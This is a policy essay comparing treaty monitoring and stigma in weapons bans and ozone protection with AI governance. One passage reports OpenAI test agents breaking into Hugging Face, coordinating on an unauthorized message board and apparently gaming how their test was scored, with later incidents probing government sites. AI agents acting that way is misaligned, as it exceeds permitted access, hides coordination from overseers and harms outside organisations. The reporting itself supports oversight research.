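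Countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the protocol controls. In their 2022 scientific assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if current policies continued. CFCs also trap heat, so the protocol has slowed global warming. Barrett cites an estimate that by 2007 it had reduced greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto was meant to.

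Many factories replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which leave the ozone layer alone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce these as well, using the same combination of delays, payments and trade restrictions. China and India negotiated different timetables:

- **China** had to freeze its HFC use in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045.
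- **India** must freeze its use in 2028 and cut it by 85 per cent by 2047.

China accepted the Kigali Amendment in June 2021 and India ratified it that September, a year before the US Senate approved it with bipartisan support. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, an Institute of Directors article by Barrett and others, credits the amendment's trade rule, which makes ratification more attractive as more countries join. But members don't have to stop trading HFCs with non-parties until 2033, more than eleven years after China and India joined. By 2021 both countries had spent three decades in a treaty that had paid for their conversions and given them later deadlines, so they had less to fear from joining the amendment than from joining the original protocol in 1987.

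## Monitoring by campaigners and scientists in place of inspectors

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors who can enter a factory, so scientists had to discover the illegal CFC-11 production from air samples. The three weapons bans have no standing inspectorate of their own either. Their members mostly report on themselves, and campaigners check what they can from outside. Monitoring by campaigners and scientists is weaker than inspection in most ways, but it can also cover states that have not joined a treaty, which inspectors normally cannot enter.

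### Self-reports and an almost unused procedure

Governments argued about inspections while drafting the landmine ban. At a meeting Germany hosted near Bonn in April 1997, some delegations wanted the checks usual in a disarmament treaty. Others saw the ban as humanitarian law, which relies mainly on publicity and states' own discipline. Antipersonnel mines are also hard to inspect for. A soldier can bury one in minutes, so inspectors would have to search whole borders instead of a few known sites.

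The mine ban treaty's drafters settled for little verification, and the cluster munitions convention followed their example. The nuclear ban treaty relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check civilian nuclear material, and its parties have not yet chosen anyone to verify disarmament.

Each party to the landmine ban must report every year on its stocks, its mined land and its progress in clearing it. In recent years only about half have done so, and a government that has secretly laid mines is unlikely to report it. For suspected breaches, Article 8 of the treaty sets out a procedure:

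- A party sends a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the accused party has 28 days to answer.
- If the answer is unsatisfactory, the matter can go to the next meeting of the parties, or to a special meeting if a third of them agree.
- The meeting can send up to nine experts to establish the facts, by majority vote if there is no consensus.
- The experts can spend up to 14 days in the accused country, including up to seven at any one site.

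The accused party must admit the experts, so a majority of members could lawfully send a mission to a country over its government's objection. The cluster munitions convention has a similar request procedure but does not provide for a team of experts.

In 2025, Thailand invoked Article 8 against Cambodia over the mines on their border. Nobody had used the article in the treaty's first 26 years, according to Thailand (2025). Thailand sent its first letter on 24 July. The Secretary-General asked for more information, which Thailand supplied on 22 August, and Cambodia replied in October. By then more Thai soldiers had stepped on mines. After another explosion on 10 November, Thai PBS World reported that at least seven soldiers had lost limbs.

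That December, Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked the Secretary-General to help set up an independent fact-finding mission. It warned that letting a party plant mines and "simply deny it without consequence" would erode the treaty's authority. The Cambodian Mine Action and Victim Assistance Authority's *Statement of Cambodia on request under article 8* (2025) said that Cambodia had laid no antipersonnel mines since joining the treaty, and called for a cooperative investigation based on evidence. Thailand's ambassador replied that a government acting in good faith had no reason to refuse a mission, according to The Nation's *Thailand tells Ottawa Convention meeting that Cambodia violated landmine ban*.

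In June 2026 the Thai army took observers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to one of the sites and briefed them on the alleged use of mines, according to The Nation's *Thailand opens border area to ASEAN observers near Preah Vihear* (2026). A tour led by one side's army is a poor substitute for a mission that can question both sides. In November, The National reported that *Landmine Monitor 2026* still treated their use there as unconfirmed. The delay matters because the case depends partly on how new the mines looked when soldiers found them.

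### How the campaigners' Monitor works

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines set up *Landmine Monitor* in June 1998. The campaign later merged with the one against cluster munitions, and a single research programme, usually called the Monitor, now covers both treaties. Its editors call it the "de facto monitoring regime" for the two bans but say it is "not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime".

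More than a dozen researchers, covering over 30 countries, contributed to the 2025 landmine edition. They collect government statements, the parties' annual reports, court records, news coverage, photographs, and data from hospitals and clearance teams. They make some field visits but do not report from war zones. Some of the best information comes from governments that are legally required to publish it. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) includes a note on the planned Turkish transfer to Ukraine, which the State Department disclosed to Congress just before the report went to print.

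Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) separates "new use", which it states as fact, from "reported or alleged use", which it could not verify. The distinction can depend on physical details. In September 2024, photographs from southern Lebanon appeared to show Chinese-made bomblets after Israeli air strikes. Bomblets of this type have a ribbon that unfolds to steady them as they fall, but the ribbon on one of them was still folded. The report concluded that the bomblets had probably been in a Hezbollah store that Israel bombed, so the photographs did not show that anyone had fired cluster munitions.

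Physical remains often identify a weapon better than they identify its user. A bomblet found in Ukraine in 2025 had Korean lettering and the designation "JU-90", which showed that it was North Korean but not who had fired it. The Monitor counted at least 25 Russian reports of Ukrainian cluster attacks inside Russia between August 2024 and July 2025 but could not verify any of them. In Myanmar, by contrast, it accepted remnants found after air strikes as proof of use, although the military denied that its bombs met the convention's definition of a cluster munition.

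The same caution applies to the treaty's own members. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026), which summarizes the next edition, reports no confirmed use by any party. It mentions the bombings in Mali, a party to the treaty, but says it was not possible to confirm who used the weapons.

Casualty figures are less certain than findings about use. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data* (2026) covered 40 countries in June, and the final count in November covered at least 54 countries and areas. The Monitor's casualty editor, Loren Persi, said it could be years before anyone knows the true toll of cluster munitions in Ukraine (UN News, *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running*, 2025).

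A committee reviews each edition before publication. It includes representatives of five of the campaign's member organizations, the Monitor's team leaders and campaign staff. Nine members of the treaty, including Norway, Germany and Canada, helped fund the 2025 landmine edition, as did the United States. The American money paid only for research on subjects such as casualties, clearance and aid, not for the chapters on who uses, makes and stockpiles mines. The Monitor says its donors do not necessarily endorse its contents.

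The programme was once much larger. In the early 2000s it had more than 100 researchers in about 90 countries, and its first report ran to more than 1,000 pages, compared with 200 in 2026. The report is shorter partly because the country profiles moved online.

Recent aid cuts also threaten the Monitor's sources of information. After the American freeze on foreign aid in 2025, further grant cuts reduced the capacity to clear cluster munitions in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan. Clearance teams record the types of weapon they find and are often the first to hear about accidents. With fewer teams, casualties and new use of the weapons are easier to miss.

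### Breaches it exposed and the charge of bias

The clearest success was in Yemen. In May 2013 Human Rights Watch reported that Republican Guard troops had laid thousands of mines near their camps north-east of the capital during the 2011 uprising. The campaign raised this with the government, which admitted the breach that November. But the government had less reason to protect the troops by then, because the president they had served left office in 2012.

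Governments that are still responsible for the troops accused of a breach have been less forthcoming. In 2001 the Monitor reported a strong possibility that Uganda, a party to the treaty, had used mines in the Congolese city of Kisangani the year before. Uganda denied it, and nobody established what had happened. Ukraine's promised inquiry into the mines around Izium was still open in mid-2025, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

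Critics can fairly object that the campaigners are assessing a treaty they promote. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign, contributes to the Monitor and sits on the committee that reviews it. Mary Wareham, who led research on ban policy for the 2025 edition, also argued publicly that year against the European withdrawals. When Human Rights Watch released the 2026 findings, one of its directors called the landmine ban "one of the world's most successful humanitarian disarmament treaties".

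The Monitor's findings show less bias than this arrangement might suggest. It has accused Ukraine, a treaty member with wide sympathy among the Monitor's donors, of using and producing mines. It has also declined to endorse accusations against Israel and the United States that it could not verify, as Monitor policy researcher Nicolo Scarpat explained in The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026).

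Bias is more likely in what the Monitor chooses to cover. Its annual reports include counts of the people hurt by mines, but no estimates of how many soldiers or how much territory minefields may have saved. The Monitor is therefore a fairly good source on who used a weapon, but a poor one for judging whether it was wise to give that weapon up.

Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian group that also clears mines, has published the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor since 2018. The Monitor compares the conduct of every state, including those that haven't joined the nuclear ban treaty, with each of the treaty's prohibitions. It has questioned whether Kazakhstan, a party to the treaty, breaks the rule against assistance by letting Russia test missiles at the Sary Shagan range. It relies for the size of arsenals on estimates by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that uses official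 statements, leaks and satellite images.

Satellite images can reveal much about a country that has not joined a treaty. In 2021 American researchers using commercial satellite images found about 120 unannounced missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in north-western China. But the images could not show how many silos would hold missiles, or how many warheads each missile would carry.

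### What inspectors can do that campaigners cannot

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW has roughly 500 staff and a budget of around 80 million euros a year. Its inspectors routinely visit declared chemical plants, and they watched members destroy their stockpiles. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, with as little as 12 hours' notice. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection.

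| | The Monitor | Landmine ban's expert mission | OPCW inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Public sources, interviews and some field visits | Up to 14 days in the accused country | Declared sites routinely, any site after a challenge |
| Right of entry | None | Yes, once a majority of parties agrees | Yes |
| States outside the treaty | Covers them | Cannot enter | Cannot normally enter |
| Results | Annual findings on every state | No mission before December 2025 | Verified destruction of 72,304 tonnes of declared weapons |

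The OPCW's greatest achievement is the destruction of every declared chemical weapons stockpile, completed in July 2023. Its inspectors verified the destruction inside Russian and American depots, where campaigners could not have gone to count the weapons. Landmine destruction has no comparable inspection, so the figure of 55 million destroyed mines depends largely on what governments reported.

The inspectors have been much less effective against a member that lies. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the OPCW oversaw their removal and destruction. Its investigators later found that Syrian government forces had kept using chemical weapons, including at Douma in 2018, and its experts never accepted the declaration as complete while Bashar al-Assad was in power. No member has requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because a search that found nothing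 would embarrass the government that asked for it. Strong legal powers can therefore go unused for the same political reasons as the landmine ban's weaker ones.

### How air samples exposed the CFC-11 production

Scientists did not have to enter any country to detect the CFC-11, which has no natural source and remains in the air for about half a century. They could work out total emissions from the way its concentration changed:

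emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount that broke down

Suppose the air holds 5.5 million tonnes of a gas and one part in 55 breaks down each year. Without new emissions, the total would fall by 100,000 tonnes a year. If it falls by only 30,000, new emissions must have added 70,000. Old refrigerators and insulating foam are expected to leak some of the gas, but these emissions should slowly decline once production ends.

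In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. The concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a source in the north. Other pollutants in the same air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

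In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group based in London, published *Blowing It*, in which 18 Chinese companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam and said it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. These admissions showed which industry was using CFC-11 but could not establish how much it used, since traders may exaggerate how common a practice is.

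In 2019, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on observations*, by Matthew Rigby and colleagues, estimated how much the region's emissions had grown. The researchers used frequent measurements from Gosan, on a South Korean island, and Hateruma, on a Japanese one. When the wind blew from a polluted area, the concentration of CFC-11 at the station rose for hours or days. They ran weather models backwards to estimate where the gas had come from and how much each region had released. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise.

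China had begun inspecting foam makers in mid-2018. It found two illegal production sites with about 30 tonnes of CFC-11, and officials said such small amounts could not explain the global increase. They were right about the amount they had found, which was less than half a per cent of the yearly increase Rigby's team measured. The government then tightened its checks on factories that make carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, and planned its own monitoring network. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province fined a foam company and jailed its owner for using CFC-11.

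By then emissions were falling, and two papers published in February 2021 found that much of the fall came from the same region. Montzka and colleagues, in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimated that world emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes in a year, to 52,000, about the level before the rise. Sunyoung Park and colleagues, in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that the region's emissions were about 10,000 tonnes a year lower in 2019 than in 2014–2017.

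Exposure may not be the only cause of the decline. Park's team found that emissions of two related chemicals had fallen one or two years before those of CFC-11, so production may have begun to drop before the first paper appeared. China was already closing many polluting factories for other reasons. Exposure and the inspections that followed probably helped to end the remaining production and made restarting it riskier. Some of the damage will continue, because foam made in those years could hold 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of additional CFC-11.

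Scientists can measure the gas without the emitting country's consent because it drifts abroad. South Korea and Japan could sample it on their own islands, and China had no legal or practical way to stop them. Instruments abroad can also record the tremors from an underground nuclear explosion. North Korea never signed the nuclear test ban, but the treaty's monitoring network detected all six of its tests.

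Even so, the scientists who traced the CFC-11 emissions were lucky that two suitable stations were downwind of eastern China. There were too few stations near India, Africa or South America to locate the rest of the global rise. The scientists also had no power to order anyone to stop making the gas. China had a legal duty to act because it was a party to the Montreal Protocol.

### What outsiders can see of AI development

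Training an advanced AI system releases no chemical comparable to CFC-11, but it does need thousands of specialized chips, which use a great deal of electricity. The research group Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of large data centres from satellite images, building and pollution permits, and company statements. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so analysts can estimate how much power a building can use by counting the cooling units on and around it and working out how much heat they can remove. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed xAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts.

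Outsiders have already found an AI company running more gas turbines than its neighbours knew about. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal group, photographed 35 turbines at xAI's first Memphis site without entering the property. xAI had applied for a permit for 15, and thermal images showed that most of the 35 were running.

But a site's power use is only a rough guide to its computing capacity. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, a 1,000-megawatt site can run about 700,000 chips. If newer chips do twice as much work with the same electricity, the site has twice the capacity but looks the same from above. Satellite images also can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A developer can also divide training among several smaller sites, and China has fewer public permits to consult.

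Progress in algorithms makes the measurement less useful every year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, the requirement would halve three times in two years, so a developer could match today's result with an eighth of the computing. Across the plausible range, the fraction would be between about 1/3 and 1/28. Developers can keep these improvements secret because they consist of ideas and code.

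Tests of published models provide more direct evidence of what a system can do. Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run and test them without permission. Most leading American models are available only through the company's own service, which the company can change or withdraw. Results depend on how testers set up the model. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62.7 per cent with its standard software and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with software that used features OpenAI had designed.

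Outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, even though such a model can do harm outside the company. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed a break-in whose source outsiders did not know. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attack had probably come from its own AI agents, which it had been testing on hacking tasks.

OpenAI gave access to two nonprofit groups that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, and both published reports on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

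These reports went far beyond what Hugging Face could have learned from its own records. But unlike OPCW inspectors, METR and Redwood had no right to demand evidence, and a company that grants access can decide which records to show and whether to invite the same investigators again. Hugging Face could see that someone had entered its systems, as a farmer can find a mine, but the agents' message board was inside OpenAI, where no satellite image, permit or public test would have revealed it.

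## Whether stigma could restrain AI developers outside a treaty

Campaigners can shame a company or a government only for conduct they know about, so the limits on outside monitoring of AI also limit stigma. People must then come to see that conduct as disgraceful. The weapons bans suggest six conditions that help this to happen:

- people can see the victims
- nobody can aim the harm
- the weapon has only modest military value
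- armies have substitutes
- the banned object is easy to define
- few companies profit from it

Landmines met all six conditions, at least for armies that did not expect an invasion. Cluster munitions are harder to define and more useful against a large army, and fewer states have joined the treaty banning them. Nuclear weapons have visible victims and cause harm far beyond any target, but the states that own them consider them vital and irreplaceable. Three cases can't show which conditions matter most, so the list is only a rough guide.

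### Frontier AI and superintelligence against the six conditions

Superintelligence means AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it, so it has no victims. Some people say that today's frontier AI has harmed them. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. But cases like this lead people to demand safer chatbots rather than a ban on superintelligence. Campaigners against superintelligence can point to warning signs such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but that attack injured nobody, and photographs of its effects are unlikely to move people as pictures of amputees did.

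The campaigners' case is stronger for harm that nobody can aim. If a company lost control of a superintelligent system, the system could harm the company's own country as easily as a rival's, and mines are similarly indiscriminate. However, anyone can see how a mine works, while experts disagree about whether a superintelligent system would escape control at all. The case is weaker for many of the harms of existing AI, such as cyberattacks, because people can aim them.

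AI's military value makes stigma much less likely to restrain its developers. Governments want frontier AI for intelligence, cyber operations and weapons, and many officials expect the leading country to gain a lasting advantage. The best reply is that a system nobody can control has no military value to its owner, but that argument appeals to self-interest and can persuade governments without any stigma.

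Suppose a government expects to gain 100 if it builds superintelligence and keeps control, and to lose 1,000 if it loses control. If *p* is the chance of losing control and *S* is the cost of stigma, the government will go ahead when

100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* > *S*

Without stigma, the government goes ahead with the project if it puts the risk, *p*, below 9.1 per cent. A stigma penalty of 4 lowers that limit only to 8.7 per cent. Persuading the government that the risk is 10 per cent instead of 5 would stop the project even without stigma. The figures are invented, but stigma will make little difference whenever it is this small compared with the stakes.

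Campaigners can be more hopeful about substitutes. A ban on superintelligence could still allow specialized systems that predict protein shapes or help programmers, and these might provide much of the economic benefit. But they would not give a government the general advantage over its rivals that it hopes to get from superintelligence. A developer could also gradually make a permitted system more general.

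A treaty would also have to define which AI systems it covers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy often object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy. A treaty could define the systems it covers by a measurable limit, such as the amount of computing used in training. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing a developer needs, so a fixed limit would gradually stop covering dangerous systems.

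AI developers also have more money at stake than mine makers did. An antipersonnel mine could cost as little as a few dollars, and few companies depended on selling it. American technology companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, much of it in data centres that they hope to use for more capable models. DuPont's support for limits on CFCs shows that a large industry can accept a ban, but DuPont had a replacement to sell. AI companies might accept a ban on superintelligence if they could profit from safer products, though several say superintelligence is their goal.

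### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a person approving each strike, is the closest real test of whether stigma could restrain AI developers outside a treaty. A drone is not autonomous if a remote operator chooses its targets, and an autonomous weapon doesn't have to use AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

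Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared it with the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. They argued that the new campaign had copied those earlier successes without adapting enough to a different problem. Autonomy is a function that an army can add to many kinds of weapon, so a ban can't simply name an object. Armies also expect autonomy to be very useful.

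Rosert and Sauer also thought that the campaign relied too much on the argument that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers, because better technology could weaken it. They recommended emphasizing human dignity more, requiring human control instead of banning a type of weapon, and reconsidering where to negotiate. Military powers have exploited the weakness in the argument about civilians. At talks in July 2022, according to Human Rights Watch, Russia, India and the United States argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties, and Russia added that a machine cannot panic. The campaign now asks for bans on autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and for limits on other autonomous weapons.

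In February 2026, Kamnerdrat compared the campaign with the landmine movement and gave three reasons why the campaign has stalled. Critics can call it alarmist because the harm it warns of has not yet happened. It has not won over any permanent member of the UN Security Council, whereas France and Britain broke with the United States over landmines. It is also divided, because its leaders pressed academics and roboticists to drop arguments about arms races and talk only about civilians.

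The first reason is already out of date. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls the weapons "already a reality", and activists cited in Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) say that armies in a few conflicts have used armed drones able to strike independently. But investigators often can't establish how much a human was involved in a particular attack. A mine victim's injuries usually show what kind of weapon caused them, while someone hit by a drone may never learn whether a person or a program chose the target.

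The division Kamnerdrat describes probably matters less than major powers' lack of support. A more united campaign might have better arguments, but it would still have to persuade governments that expect to need the weapon.

**The November 2026 conference.** Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) shows that by December 2025 their expert group had agreed only provisionally on how to describe these weapons. The chair told a UN (2026) preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign's director accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

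Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument before the review conference in Geneva, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports, and Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings.

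The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. Its president said the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

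UN resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons have wide support, but it has hardly grown. In 2023, 164 states voted for the first one in a General Assembly committee. Computer Weekly lists Russia and India among the five states that voted against it and China among the eight that abstained. In 2024 the committee vote was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The full Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and 163 states supported the committee's resolution in October 2026.

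The number of states ready to begin negotiations on the expert group's text has grown faster. It was 42 in September 2025, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will (2025), and over 70 by August 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

The American government has become less willing to discuss military AI. It voted for a UN resolution on the subject in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, saying the later resolution could lead towards "global governance", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Diplomatic pressure from more than 150 states did not prevent that change.

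Canada in 1996 and Norway in 2006 responded to disappointing CCW conferences by starting their own talks. No government has yet done the same after the Geneva conference, where the reported calls to consider a separate process came from observers and former military officers. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, four of the seven countries behind the failed proposal, helped organise the cluster munitions talks, so they know how to start such a process. The new two-year mandate gives cautious governments a reason to wait.

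### Bans made before the harm

States can ban a weapon before it has many victims. In October 1995, at a CCW review conference in Vienna, they adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. No army was known to have used such a weapon widely in war, though a Chinese state company was already offering one for sale and the United States had been developing lasers that could blind people.

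The major powers took part in those talks and adopted the protocol by consensus. China ratified it in 1998, Russia in 1999 and the United States in 2009. The Pentagon had announced its own policy against lasers designed to blind people weeks before the conference agreed on the text, so the campaign influenced American policy before a treaty existed.

Armies gave up little under the ban, which prohibits only lasers specifically designed to blind. They can still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs and disable enemy sensors. Most people can also easily imagine being blinded. Blinding lasers had few visible victims, and soldiers could aim them, but they met the other four conditions for stigma. This suggests that visible victims and indiscriminate harm help create stigma but aren't essential.

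The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit, where no country had put any. The United States and the Soviet Union helped write it, and both could already hit each other with missiles launched from the ground. The 1899 Hague conference placed a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. When a second conference renewed the ban in 1907, however, France, Germany and Russia would not sign, because flying machines were starting to look useful.

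These cases support acting early, before armies and companies depend on a technology. They are poor precedents for an AI treaty that the United States or China has refused to join, because the major powers agreed to the successful bans from the start.

### Signs of stigma in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. A month later the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster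 Steve Bannon and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

The range of signers is impressive, but most don't build AI and give up nothing by signing. Employees who speak out have more to lose, so the open letter that AI company workers published in July 2026 may be better evidence. Refusing to do the work would be stronger evidence still. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But Palantir and other companies took on the project, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

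Surveys in the United States and Britain show broad unease about advanced AI. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it. A YouGov poll for the British campaign group ControlAI in January 2025 found that 60 per cent of people in Britain favoured a ban on AI smarter than humans. Both sponsors want such limits, and respondents did not have to weigh them against the danger of another country getting ahead.

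Attitudes to AI differ considerably between countries. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed 25 countries, but not China. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole. The question was also about products, so the answers are weak evidence of what Chinese people think of superintelligence.

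The companies' language suggests the stigma is weak. In June 2025 Meta named its new research division Meta Superintelligence Labs, a name it would hardly have chosen if "superintelligence" were a shameful word. Microsoft was more defensive that November, when it announced it would pursue "humanist superintelligence" that stays under human control. It evidently felt some need to address the public's fear, but it did not renounce the goal.

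**Pauses after incidents.** Companies have paused some work, which is a greater sacrifice than making a statement. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again after further incidents, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume once confident in additional safeguards.

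Security and legal risk explain these pauses better than stigma. The companies' systems had broken into other organizations' computers, which could lead to lawsuits and official investigations, and the companies needed time to fix the faults. A developer acting mainly from shame would hesitate to build the system even after engineers had fixed it. Fear of public anger may have made the pauses longer or encouraged the companies to announce them. Stronger evidence of stigma would be a company giving up a profitable, lawful model that it thought it could control, because employees, customers or investors considered it wrong to build.

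### Pressure in the United States and China

American campaigners can use all the usual channels for stigma. Journalists can publish leaks, employees can resign in public and voters can press legislators. Africanews reported in November 2026 that protesters had demanded human control over AI after Anthropic's stock market listing. But a listing brings in shareholders who expect profits. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so other investors can't force him to change course. American officials can also answer any demand for restraint by saying that China would take the lead.

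Campaigners have much less freedom in China. The government controls the main news outlets and closely supervises independent groups, so a Chinese version of the landmine campaign would need official approval. Foreign investors have limited influence too. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early work, and since January 2025 the United States has restricted American investment in some Chinese AI companies.

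Even so, stigma can affect Chinese conduct through scientists and the state. When the researcher He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had created the first gene-edited babies, more than 100 Chinese scientists condemned him. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison the following year. No treaty on gene editing bound China, although its own guidelines already prohibited his work. But the government had little to gain from gene-edited babies, whereas it treats leadership in AI as a national goal.

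China also seems to care how other governments see its position on military AI. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. It favours a definition so narrow that few weapons would meet it. It abstained in 2023 when Russia and India voted no, and the reports from Geneva in November 2026 did not list it among the leading opponents of binding rules. These positions have protected its reputation without requiring it to give up any weapons.

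If stigma grew only in the United States, Chinese developers might gain from American restraint, and American companies would use that possibility to argue against restraint. Scientists have the best chance of making the same conduct unacceptable in both countries. In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Yao, Bengio and Hinton were among those who signed the resulting statement. It did not bind any company, but it identified a specific act that engineers in both countries could refuse to help with.

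## Whether a treaty coalition could press the United States and China on AI

Governments have already written one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states, is separate from the European Union. It adopted the convention in May 2024. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the talks took two years and included 11 non-member states, among them the United States. Parties must keep AI from undermining democratic institutions and set rules on transparency and oversight, such as a requirement to identify AI-generated content to users.

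The convention is not yet in force. In late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. China has not signed. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council members, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a Council member and none of its 27 states has signed separately, so the three member ratifications will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine.

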